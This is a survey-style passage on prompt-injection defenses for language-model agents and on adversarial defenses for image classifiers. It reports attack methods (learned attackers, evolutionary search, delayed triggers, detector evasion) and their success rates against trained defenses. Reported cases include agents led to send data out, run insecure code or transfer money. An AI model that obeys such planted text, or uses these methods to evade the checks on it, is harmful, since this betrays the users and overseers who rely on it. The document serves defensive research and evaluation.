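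Li and colleagues found a related bias in models fine-tuned to resist injection. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and measured how often the model refused each. A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second questions, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original model. With SecAlign, the figures were 3.5% and 34%. The attack examples in such training usually put the injected command late in the text, and the models seem to have learned to associate late text with attacks. This fits SecAlign's own earlier tests, in which an injected command worked more often at the beginning of the data than at the end.

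Detectors that don't classify words can also depend on the texts their developers chose. Attention Tracker, like Data Sentinel and MELON, examines how the model reacts to a text. It flags an input when the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction. In a 2025 evaluation, Jia and colleagues reported that Attention Tracker scored perfectly on standard data but missed a large share of attacks in other data.

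*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) offers weaker evidence, from an independent researcher testing his own tool. The tool's handwritten patterns caught about 92% of injections that openly override instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones that lack the usual keywords. When he attacked one of the tool's other detectors with texts adapted to it, the number caught fell from 19 of 20 to none.

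Munirathinam proposes combining detectors that depend on different signals, so that an attacker has to evade them all. He wrote 20 texts that evaded one detector, and the full set caught all of them. But he had adapted the texts only to that one detector, so they were mostly a static attack on the full set. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks also evaded several detectors used together. The attacker only has to add each detector's score to the objective, much as Carlini and Wagner merged a classifier and a detector into one function.

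### False alarms among 10,000 documents

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents, 5 of which contain an injection. Let $t$ be the share of malicious documents that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{5t}{5t+9{,}995f}$$

Carlini and Wagner wanted detectors compared at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a detector that catches every attack would raise 5 correct alarms and about 100 false ones on about 10,000 documents containing 5 attacks, so about one flag in 21 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.05%.

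Li and colleagues measured much higher false-positive rates on ordinary text. At PromptGuard 2's 7.4%, the agent would flag about 740 harmless documents, and at the 13.8% of Protect AI's detector, about 1,380. These calculations assume that the detector catches all five attacks. If the attackers adapt and it catches only one, the number of false alarms stays the same, and at $f$ = 1% only about one flag in 101 is correct.

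The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to flagged documents. A person can check 105 documents to find 5 bad ones, and many companies would accept that. An agent working alone must do without any flagged document, and a task often requires several documents. If a task needs five and each harmless one has an independent 13.8% chance of being flagged, about 52% of tasks lose at least one. This is close to the result for Protect AI's detector, with which Gemini solved about 47% fewer tasks. For PromptGuard, the same calculation predicts that 32% of tasks lose a document, but Gemini solved only two fewer tasks out of 72. False-alarm rates from one collection of texts are therefore a poor guide to another, and a company would have to measure them on its own documents.

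### Crude attacks

Supporters of detectors can reply that most attackers are not researchers with a search algorithm. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They consider detectors easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, but only as a limited part of a larger defense.

Some detectors stop some crude attacks. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99.9% of the unaltered injections from a public collection, and PIGuard stopped the fixed AgentDojo template. But Azure Prompt Shield missed about two fifths of the same public injections, and Model Armor had little effect on the template. A company that buys a detector to stop crude attacks should check that it does, because a detector can fail against crude attacks as well as adaptive ones.

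The reply also depends on crude attacks remaining crude. Hackett and colleagues changed characters without access to a detector's weights, and an attacker can automate such changes for any text. Once somebody publishes a text that passes a popular detector, others can copy it without understanding why it works. A detector with few false alarms is still worth running, since it costs little to run and forces attackers to do some work, but it should not be the reason for giving an agent permission to send payments.

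## Training models to resist attacks

In adversarial training, developers train the main model itself on attack inputs paired with the answers it should give, whereas adding a detector leaves that model unchanged. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine image defenses in 2018, only the two that relied on adversarial training kept the robustness they had claimed. Since 2024, developers of language models have tried the same approach against prompt injection, at first training on much weaker attacks.

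### Weak and strong attacks in the training loop

The simplest version of adversarial training generates adversarial images once and adds them to the training set with their correct labels. The network learns to handle those images, but an attacker can compute new ones against the trained network.

Developers can avoid this by generating new adversarial images throughout training, but the attack that generates them has to be strong. The option that needs the least computation is a one-step attack, which moves every pixel value by the full budget $e$ in the direction the gradient indicates. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* trained a large network with this attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, using a budget of 8/255. The network labelled 95% of images correctly under the one-step attack and 0% under PGD.

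Training against a one-step attack can reduce the loss in two ways. The network can become less sensitive to small changes, or its loss can become so uneven around each training image that a single step misses the harmful images nearby. The second outcome is gradient masking, and training can produce it because the loss on the attack's images falls in either case.

The same paper put a strong attack inside the training loop and wrote the goal as one objective:

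$$\min_{w}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)}\ \Big[\max_{d\,:\;|d_i|\,\le\, e}\ L\big(f_w(x+d),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights $w$. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run PGD against the current weights to find a harmful change $d$ for every image in the batch.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels.
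3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, treating each $d$ as fixed.

A theorem by the mathematician John Danskin justifies the third step, even though new weights would also change which $d$ is worst. The theorem applies only if the inner search finds the true maximum. If the search is weak, training can reduce the loss by making harmful images harder for the search to find.

When trained on images attacked with seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), the same large network labelled 46% of images correctly under PGD attack. That was far lower than 95%, but it was a real measurement of robustness.

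### Limits and costs on images

The objective covers only changes of up to $e$ per pixel value. It does not train the network to resist changes of up to 16/255, a rotated image, or an attack that changes a few pixels a great deal. Evaluators can state this limit exactly because the robustness claim covers the same set of attacks used in training.

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because each update needs several runs of the network to find the attack. With seven attack steps, it takes about eight times as much. In the 2017 experiment, accuracy on clean images also fell from 95% to 87%.

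Robust accuracy has risen steadily since then, but the gains have taken a lot of computation. In 2024 the leading entries in the *RobustBench* ranking reached about 74% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy of about 93%. They used much larger networks and millions of artificially generated training images. The best of these classifiers still misclassify about a quarter of the images when an attacker makes changes that people barely notice.

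### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It ranks text by source, with the developer's standing instructions at the top, user messages below them, and tool output at the bottom. When two levels conflict, the model should follow the higher one.

The model learns to put higher-ranked instructions first by training on synthetic examples. Another language model writes a text in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and the correct answer is the one the trained model would have given without the lower-ranked instruction. The attacks are therefore written in advance, without any search for texts that defeat the model in its current state. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini this way, but the best of AgentDojo's supplied attack templates still succeeded against it in about 23% of cases.

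### Google's fine-tuning of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained a commercial model on much stronger attacks. In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarize an email or a calendar invitation. The conversation also contains private information, such as a passport number, and the attacker wants the model to email it out or write it into a shared calendar event. The attacker has to plant a single text that works across many conversations, without knowing the private details in them.

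They searched for such texts with three methods. Tree of Attacks (TAP) and an actor-critic method produce ordinary language, while beam search produces strings of random-looking tokens. Finding a text that was highly successful against Gemini 2.0 without defenses cost less than $10.

To build the training set, Shi and colleagues created varied conversations with different tools and private details. They then used texts from the three searches as seeds for a fourth method, which produced many thousands of successful attacks. To get correct answers, they ran the model again with a warning in the prompt and kept only the responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. Gemini 2.5 learned from these pairs of attacks and correct answers, and from additional reinforcement learning.

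The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar tests show how well the resistance carries over. The table gives success rates for attacks that Shi and colleagues optimized separately against each model, in the Flash versions:

| Scenario and model | TAP | Actor-critic | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, Gemini 2.0 | 99.8% | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| Email, Gemini 2.5 | 53.6% | 40.8% | 4.2% |
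| Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Calendar, Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 59.6% | 0% |

The reported average reduction of about 47% is in percentage points, since the average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. An attacker would choose the most effective method, though. With the best of the three, the success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email but only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar. The training nearly stopped attacks that used random-looking strings but did much less against fluent text.

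Shi and colleagues ran 1,799 prompts containing attack texts optimized against Gemini 2.0, with tools that weren't used in training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at this static test.

The three search methods used to test the model also generated its training attacks, so even these adaptive results may overstate its resistance. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot quantify its resistance to other methods. One such method, the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues, succeeded on all 80 AgentDojo cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, it generated a separate text for each case, which is easier than finding one text that works across many conversations, and it attacked a larger model in the same family. The two papers also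 share several authors, so that result isn't fully independent.

The training did not visibly harm Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched other leading models in a public ranking based on users' preferences. Adversarial training on images has usually reduced accuracy on clean inputs, and Shi and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to the idea that such training always harms performance. Resisting attacks may conflict less with ordinary performance on text than on images. A network that must ignore small changes to pixels loses information it would otherwise use, whereas an agent rarely needs to follow the instructions in a stranger's email to summarize it.

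Shi and colleagues put eight external defenses around Gemini 2.0 and attacked each with texts optimized against the undefended model and with texts optimized against the defended one. In 8 of 24 combinations of defense and search method, the texts optimized against the undefended model worked better, so the adaptive attack failed as a test of the defense in those cases. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model can give the search a noisy signal while harmful texts still exist. This closely resembles gradient masking, an older problem with defenses against adversarial images.

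### Meta SecAlign

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) applies SecAlign's preference training to models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that are intended for agents. It keeps the pairs of answers, one to the real instruction and one to the injected instruction, but varies the position of the injected instruction in the data because SecAlign had been weaker when the attack came first. It also takes both answers from the model before defensive training, so that the training changes the model's normal style as little as possible.

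Meta SecAlign trains on injected instructions that come from a general collection of tasks and are turned into attacks with fixed templates. It does not optimize these attacks against the model during training, so it resembles the first image defenses, which trained on attacks generated in advance.

Meta SecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. On 80 cases chosen by Nasr and colleagues, the success rate against the 70-billion-parameter version was 5% with fixed template attacks and 96% with their evolutionary search.

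### RL-Hammer, PISmith and AutoInject

The evolutionary search starts over for every case. With a learned attacker, most of the effort goes into training an attack model in advance, which can then write effective attacks for cases it has never seen. Three such attackers have since become common tests of trained defenses.

RL-Hammer comes from Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. Two of them, Arman Zharmagambetov and Chuan Guo, had also worked on Meta SecAlign, so part of the defense's own team built a tool that defeats it. The attack model writes an injection, the target responds, and the reward is 1 if the target did what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm GRPO compares each of $K$ attempts with the rest of its group:

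$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average, and $s_r$ is its standard deviation. If one attempt in ten succeeds, it gets a value of 3 and each failure gets −0.33, so the attacker learns to write more texts like the successful one. If all ten fail, every value is zero and the attacker learns nothing. Against a strong defense, all the attempts in nearly every group fail at first. RL-Hammer therefore trains against an easy target and the defended one together, so that some attempts earn a reward.

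Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, also found that after a few lucky successes, the attacker repeats them with small variations and stops exploring. PISmith rewards variety whenever the attacker's output becomes too uniform, and gives extra weight to successes while they are rare. Against the 8-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign, plain GRPO succeeded on 5% of single attempts. Adding only the extra weight raised this to 9%, adding only the reward for variety raised it to 57%, and adding both raised it to 87%.

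Yin and colleagues trained PISmith on 100 question-answering examples and tested it on 13 benchmarks, most of them about answering questions from documents or summarizing them. With ten attempts per case, PISmith succeeded practically every time, compared with 70% for RL-Hammer trained on the same data. Fixed templates had succeeded in 4% to 7% of cases. These tests show that the 8-billion-parameter model is easy to manipulate when it reads documents. They provide less evidence about agents, because Yin and colleagues left the model out of their AgentDojo tests, where it solved too few tasks to be worth attacking. On InjecAgent, which tests a single tool call, both attackers succeeded every time with ten attempts.

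The third attacker, AutoInject, comes from *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026). A model with 1.5 billion parameters writes a short ending for a fixed attack template. A second language model compares each ending with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to succeed, which gives the attacker a useful signal even when both endings fail.

AutoInject succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign on 7 of 32 pairs of tasks (21.9%), and the best template succeeded on one (3.1%). The pairs were chosen as the hardest in AgentDojo. With so few pairs, AutoInject's underlying success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 11% and 39%.

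| Attack on Meta SecAlign | Size of model | Attempts per case | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 70 billion | up to 800 | 80 AgentDojo pairs | 96% |
| AutoInject | 70 billion | up to 260 | 32 hardest AgentDojo pairs | 22% |
| RL-Hammer | 8 billion | 10, after training | 13 text benchmarks | 70% |
| PISmith | 8 billion | 10, after training | 13 text benchmarks | 100% |

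The 96% and 22% results are compatible because the attacks were run under different conditions. The evolutionary search had three times as many attempts, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its texts, and had access to the agent's full responses. AutoInject used a tiny model on harder cases. Its feedback covered whether the attack had succeeded, whether the agent had completed the user's task, and how the second model rated the text, but not the agent's responses. The 22% is a weaker lower limit on the model's vulnerability, and a defender who quoted it alone would repeat the old mistake of judging a defense by a weak attack.

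Counting attempts per case also leaves out the attempts used to train the attacker. PISmith's published schedule for AgentDojo uses 7 attacker tasks, 40 user tasks, 10 passes and 16 texts each time, or 44,800 attempts. *AutoDojo* (2026) re-ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against a GPT-4o mini agent with various defenses. Both attackers did better against nearly every defense under their published schedules than with a smaller budget matched to other attacks, and PISmith improved substantially. *AutoDojo*'s search was still the strongest attack on eight defenses.

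The learned attackers also got past the instruction hierarchy. On AgentDojo, AutoInject succeeded against GPT-4o mini in 50% of cases, and PISmith succeeded in 62% with one attempt and 78% with ten. Against OpenAI's newer GPT-5 nano, PISmith's rates were 24% and 38%. After Yin and colleagues added tasks from a second agent benchmark to PISmith's training, its rates on AgentDojo rose to 52% and 75%, so the lower rates had reflected the attacker's narrow training as much as the model's resistance.

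### Delayed triggers

An injection can take effect after a delay. The caterer's brochure could tell the agent to rename Friday's meeting the next time the secretary sends any message. The agent would then summarize the inbox correctly and rename the meeting one turn later, while the planted text is still in the conversation.

Meta SecAlign's training does not cover planted text that a model acts on only in a later turn. Each training example has one instruction, one block of data and one answer. A model that ignores the planted text and a model that has not yet acted on it give the same answer, so the training rewards them equally. Any resistance in later turns would have to carry over from the first.

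Developers of image classifiers train on the same attacks that they claim their models resist. Developers of language models usually claim resistance to more attacks than they train on. They say that the attacker may write anything in the data, but they train on only a few types of injection, which don't include delayed triggers.

### SecPO

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to min-max training for text. Sizhe Chen had led the work on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, and *SecPO* reports that adaptive attacks on Meta SecAlign succeed more than 95% of the time. It attributes this to Meta SecAlign's loss function and the weak attacks used in its training.

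The loss that Meta SecAlign inherited compares the model in training, $p$, with the model before training, $p_0$, on the same attacked text $x$. This is meant to preserve normal behaviour, but on attacked text $p_0$ behaves badly, and the comparison holds the new model close to it. SecPO asks instead how an ideal model would respond. Such a model would ignore the injection completely, so its answers to the attacked text would have the same probabilities as the old model's answers to the clean text:

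$$p_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot\mid x)=p_0(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Nobody has the ideal model, but the developers do have the old model and the clean text from which they made each attack. The new loss needs only one substitution:

$$L_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(b\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-b\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right)$$

As before, $y_w$ is the answer to the real instruction, $y_l$ is the answer to the injected one, and $b$ is 0.1. Suppose the old model favoured $y_l$ by 60 in log probability on the attacked text and $y_w$ by 40 on the clean text. After some training, the new model finds the two answers equally likely when attacked. The old loss compares 0 with −60, and $-\log\sigma(0.1\times 60)$ is about 0.002, so this example has almost no further effect on training. SecPO compares 0 with 40, and $-\log\sigma(0.1\times(-40))$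 is about 4, so training keeps pushing the model towards $y_w$. Both losses push in the same direction on any one example, but SecPO pushes harder on examples where the injection changed the old model's preference most.

The attacks come from a search that runs during training. In each round of the search for an example, Gemini models propose eight injections, the model in training responds to them, and another language model scores the responses. The next round starts from the best injection. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the strongest injection found. With 19,157 examples, one pass takes about 4.6 million attempts. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs.

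Chen, Peng and colleagues then used the injections they had already found to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without searching for new ones. The table shows their results for this model on SEP, a benchmark of ordinary instructions with a second instruction planted in the data. The first two attacks had up to 800 tries per case, while PISmith had 10, after the attacker had trained on 100 other examples.

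| Attack | No defense | Fixed attacks, old loss | Optimized attacks, old loss | Optimized attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| TAP | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The second column shows Meta SecAlign's recipe, and the last shows the complete new recipe. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability hardly changed. On AgentDojo, the evolutionary search succeeded in 8.8% of the 80 cases with the new recipe, 78.8% with Meta SecAlign's, and 81.3% with no defense. Meta SecAlign's recipe therefore protected this model in only about two of the 80 cases.

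Training on saved injections worked surprisingly well here, given that training on precomputed images had failed. The larger model was never trained on attacks designed for it, yet it did about as well as the Llama model, on which the evolutionary search succeeded in 12.3% of cases. Saved injections worked much less well with the old loss. The search then succeeded in 60.9% of cases on the larger model, compared with 29.2% on the Llama model, which had been trained on fresh attacks.

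Injections may carry over between models because they rely on persuasion that works on many models, while adversarial images depend more on the details of one network. Alternatively, the tests may have been too similar to the training. Like the training search, evolutionary search and TAP both have a language model rewrite a text according to a judge's feedback. PISmith works differently, but it had only 10 tries per case.

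Some of the resistance extended to attacks unlike the training data. The model trained only on text, but attacks that write instructions onto an image failed on all three goals tested, even with 1,600 tries. The same attacks succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against Meta SecAlign's recipe. On DTaP, a benchmark of 1,838 harder agent tasks with fixed injections, attacks succeeded in 7.6% of cases, compared with 45.9% for the older recipe and 50.8% with no defense.

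An attacker who combined all three adaptive methods would succeed in between 13.3% and 27.6% of SEP cases, depending on how often the methods succeed on the same cases. Chen, Peng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if nine checks by language models agreed, and found no errors when they tested this rule on 1,024 outputs they had labelled by hand.

Successful attacks on the trained model often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a project's documentation said the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran insecure code, and the agent did so while correctly completing the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent still completed the user's task, so the user might never notice the attack.

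Successful attacks also became more expensive. The average successful AgentDojo attack cost $5.92 against Meta SecAlign's recipe and $34.90 against the new model. The higher cost would discourage someone who attacks one mailbox for small gains, but it is negligible for an attacker who wants access to a company's files.

SecPO relies on the program to mark which text the model should trust. It cannot help when a trusted colleague forwards a malicious document and the program marks the message as trusted. Chen, Peng and colleagues also switched off the larger model's step-by-step reasoning during training and testing, and left reasoning models for later work.

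### Who attacks the new defenses

SecPO's developers ran all of these attacks themselves. They were well qualified, since one of them, Chawin Sitawarin, also worked with Nasr and colleagues. One of the evolutionary search's creators confirmed that their version was faithful. But nobody has yet designed an attack around SecPO's weaknesses. The paper appeared in October 2026, so outside groups have had little time to publish their own tests.

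Other recent defenses have the same gap. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains an agent on its own failures and tests the result with RL-Hammer. In one example, a learned injection got the undefended Llama model to transfer $500 after 20 rounds of training, while the defended model still refused. *Heads of Security* (2026) adds learned gates to a model's attention and also uses RL-Hammer. During training, the attacker succeeded 98.4% of the time on the easy target and 3.2% on the defended model. The defense may be strong, or the attacker may have learned all it could from the easy target and received too little reward from the defended model to learn to attack it.

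The same paper shows that an attacker's success can depend heavily on which model it was trained against. Attackers trained against an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in at most 4% of cases. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Luna itself succeeded in 40% of cases at one level of reasoning effort and 36% at another.

RL-Hammer and PISmith are becoming standard tests, much as PGD did for images, but a defense can happen to pass one of them and still be vulnerable to other attacks. Chen, Peng and colleagues tested SecOPD, a separate training recipe, on Qwen3.6-27B. PISmith succeeded in 9.0% of cases and evolutionary search in 86.7%. When they replaced SecOPD's training attacks with their own stronger ones, PISmith's success rate fell to 0.4%, which on its own would suggest a nearly perfect defense, but evolutionary search still succeeded in 34.4% of cases.

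Min-max training for images became credible after other researchers attacked it for years and found little beyond what its developers had reported. SecPO's weights are public, so researchers could test it the same way. Its developers also released a cheaper version of the evolutionary search, which costs less than $200 to run on all 80 AgentDojo cases.

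## Defenses whose authors ran adaptive attacks and were still broken

Developers who run an adaptive test on their own defense choose the attack, its budget and when to stop. The test is worth running because they know the defense best, and Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defenses by hand before publishing. But developers tend to test for weaknesses they have already thought of, and when a badly tuned attack fails, they can easily conclude that the defense is strong.

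### Thirteen image defenses

In image research, the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. To check whether the better-tested defenses were robust, they re-tested thirteen, chosen to cover different ideas, that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. They published every re-test they had planned, so the results don't leave out defenses that held up.

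Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses. In most cases, their attacks reduced accuracy to that of a comparable model without the defense. They sent their results to the developers, and every group agreed that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had run and used only known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without considering what needed to change for the new one.

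### Jagged gradients by design

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. An ordinary layer sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. In k-Winners-Take-All, each layer keeps only its largest values, for example the top 10%, and sets the others to zero.

Suppose a layer has 20 values and passes on only the two largest, and its second- and third-largest values are 4.02 and 4.01. A change to the image too small to see can reverse their order. The next layer then loses one of its two inputs and receives another in a different position, so the network's output may jump. The gradient describes only what happens while the same two values stay largest, so an attacker can learn almost nothing from it about larger changes. Athalye and colleagues had shown in 2018 how obfuscated gradients mislead evaluators. Most of the defenses they studied hid their gradients by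 accident, but the developers of k-Winners-Take-All did so on purpose.

They attacked the network with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They also made adversarial images for a separately trained copy of the network and tested them on the original, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, they reported 13.1% accuracy for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

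Images made to fool one network often don't fool another, even one with the same architecture, because the two can differ a great deal internally. The developers had not tried a black-box attack that queries the defended network itself. They seem to have assumed that an attack without gradients must be weaker than one with them, which is false when the gradients are useless.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss jumped up and down, and the attack found adversarial images mostly by chance. When they plotted the loss along a random direction, it jumped repeatedly while the image changed by no more than 0.1%. They therefore replaced the slope at a single point with the average slope across a region about as wide as the perturbation budget, which they estimated at each step from 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image. Averaging largely cancels out the jumps and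 preserves the overall direction. The new attack ran for 100 steps, which takes about two million evaluations per image, and reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

Adversarial training alone gives an image classifier considerable robustness, but adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all of it. The defense also disrupted the attack that generates adversarial images during training, so the network had little to learn from.

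### Attacks that stopped too early

Ensemble Diversity trains several networks, rewarding them for disagreeing about the wrong labels, and averages their predictions. If a change to a picture of a cat pushes one network towards "dog" and another towards "truck", the average may still be "cat".

This defense does nothing that should disrupt a gradient, so standard attacks ought to work on it. The developers ran many of them, but three, BIM, PGD and MIM, are nearly the same method, so where one fails the others will probably fail too. They ran each for only ten steps, and each step moved a pixel value by a tenth of the maximum allowed change. PGD starts from a random point in the permitted range. A pixel value that starts at the bottom of that range can get only to the middle in ten steps, so the attack could not reach many of the permitted images.

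Two of the published results were odd. BIM did better than PGD, although the two differ only in that BIM starts from the original image. The ensemble also reached 30.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.02, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained network. That would have been remarkable, but the developers did not discuss it in the main text.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the strongest version at a budget of 0.01, about 2.5/255. They made one change after another, and each row below includes the changes above it:

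| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Developers' own test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images, which starts from a heavily altered picture and moves back towards the original | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated a few times | 0% |

The first four changes require no understanding of the defense. Running the attack for more than 250 steps made no further difference, which is how an evaluator can tell that it has converged. The developers had stopped long before 250 steps.

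### An old technique with the wrong goal

Another of the thirteen, The Odds are Odd, is a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how the classifier's scores change. If $y$ is the label the classifier chose and $i$ is another label, it computes

$$D_i=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_n\big[Z_i(x+n)-Z_y(x+n)\big]}_{\text{large if noise changes the label}}+\underbrace{Z_y(x)-Z_i(x)}_{\text{large if the classifier is very confident}}$$

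where $Z$ stands for the raw scores and $n$ for the noise, and it flags the image if $D_i$ is too large for any $i$. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 10 on a clean photograph and by 9 after noise. Then $D$ is $-9+10=1$. PGD produces images with inflated confidence, so the lead might be 30 before noise and 12 after it, which gives 18. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its images lie close to the boundary between two labels. The lead might be 0.5, and after noise the chosen label might trail by 6, which gives 6.5. The detector would flag both.

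The developers knew that a randomized defense should be tested with expectation over transformation (EOT), so they combined EOT with projected gradient descent (PGD). The resulting images kept their wrong label under noise, but PGD still inflated the model's confidence in that label. The developers reported that the detector caught 71.4% of these images.

Tramèr and colleagues instead changed the attack's goal. They altered the cat image until the classifier's scores for it matched those for an ordinary image from another class, such as a dog. The classifier's confidence in "dog" was then normal. The basic detector caught 17% of these images, and a more compute-intensive version with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When they applied EOT to the matching goal, the detector caught none, although it wrongly flags some clean images. The defense's developers had used the right technique, but with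 an objective that could not evade their own test.

### Sabre, four years later

Sabre, a defense accepted to the 2024 IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, filters an image before classifying it. Its developers claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on photographs, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, from 29% to 11%. They wrote that Sabre resisted adaptive attacks about as well as weak ones, but by "adaptive attacks" they meant AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks not designed for Sabre. They later explained that they had taken the term to mean choosing the most effective of several attacks for each image, and that they had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work.

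Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found the problem in the evaluation code. The developers had wrapped their filter in BPDA, the technique that lets an attacker replace a useless gradient with an approximation. The filter's real gradient was perfectly usable, so BPDA threw away good information and made the attack weaker. Removing it took one line. The developers then released three revised versions of the code, and Carlini broke each of them:

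| Version | Why the supplied attack failed | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA hid a usable gradient | Removed BPDA | 0% accuracy on digits and photographs |
| Second | New rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Added BPDA | Attack success of 100% on photographs and 21% on digits |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skipped the rounding while computing the attack | 0% accuracy on photographs |
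| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% accuracy on photographs |

The 21% attack success on digits is weaker evidence for Sabre than it appears. The second version turned every pixel of a digit black or white, which removes most small changes by itself. Researchers had measured 13% attack success against this step alone, so the rest of Sabre made the defense worse. When Carlini let the pixels take eleven values instead of two, the attack succeeded every time. For photographs, he had to train the second version himself because the developers had not yet released a model.

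The published Sabre paper contained results that no correct test could produce. At a perturbation budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so a classifier cannot do better than guess, but the paper reported 92.66% accuracy. On a speech dataset, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD. The conference's reviewers had not acted on either problem, but GPT-4 pointed out both when Carlini gave it a screenshot of the paper and the 2019 checklist for evaluations.

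The developers repeated a mistake that others had made before 2018. They replied that the grey images exist in theory but that no attack is certain to find them. They also explained the speech result as a benefit of the filter, which removes noise from clean samples as well as attacked ones.

This paper shows that six years of published advice had not made such mistakes easy to catch. We can't infer from one bad paper how common they were in 2024, though Carlini notes that the same conference had accepted another defense with a flawed evaluation the year before.

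### A key the attacker does not know

Some prompt injection defenses, such as known-answer detection, rely on a secret. Before the main model reads a piece of outside text, the program gives a separate language model, the detector, an instruction to repeat a random string (the key) and ignore whatever follows, and then adds the outside text. If the detector returns the key, the program treats the text as clean. Otherwise, the text probably contains an instruction that the detector followed instead.

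In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), known-answer detection was the most effective of the existing detectors against a strong handwritten attack. It missed many weaker attacks because it flags a text only if the text distracts it from repeating a key.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, responded by making the detector easier to distract. They trained a small Mistral model to lose the key whenever the text contained a planted instruction, and they put an attacker inside the training loop:

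$$\min_{g}\ \operatorname{mean}\Big[\max_{z}\big(-\ell_g(k\mid x_z)-a\,\ell_f(t\mid x_z)\big)+b\,\ell_g(k\mid x_0)\Big]$$

Here $x_0$ is a clean text, and $x_z$ is the same text followed by a string $z$ and a planted task. The loss $\ell_g(k\mid\cdot)$ is low when the detector $g$ returns the key $k$, and $\ell_f(t\mid x_z)$ is low when the main model $f$ gives the attacker's answer $t$. The inner search looks for a string that makes the detector return the key while the main model gives the attacker's answer. The outer step trains the detector not to return the key on such texts and to return it on clean ones. The constants $a$ and $b$ were both 1.

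This is the min-max idea from adversarial training, but the inner search was weak. It looked for a single string to use with every example, running ten steps of GCG in each of three rounds. The total was 30 steps, compared with the usual 500 for one string.

Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the weights of both models and the wording of the detection instruction and withheld only the key, as Kerckhoffs recommended for ciphers. In tests with seven kinds of user task and nine existing attacks, the detector missed at most 7% of planted texts and raised almost no false alarms.

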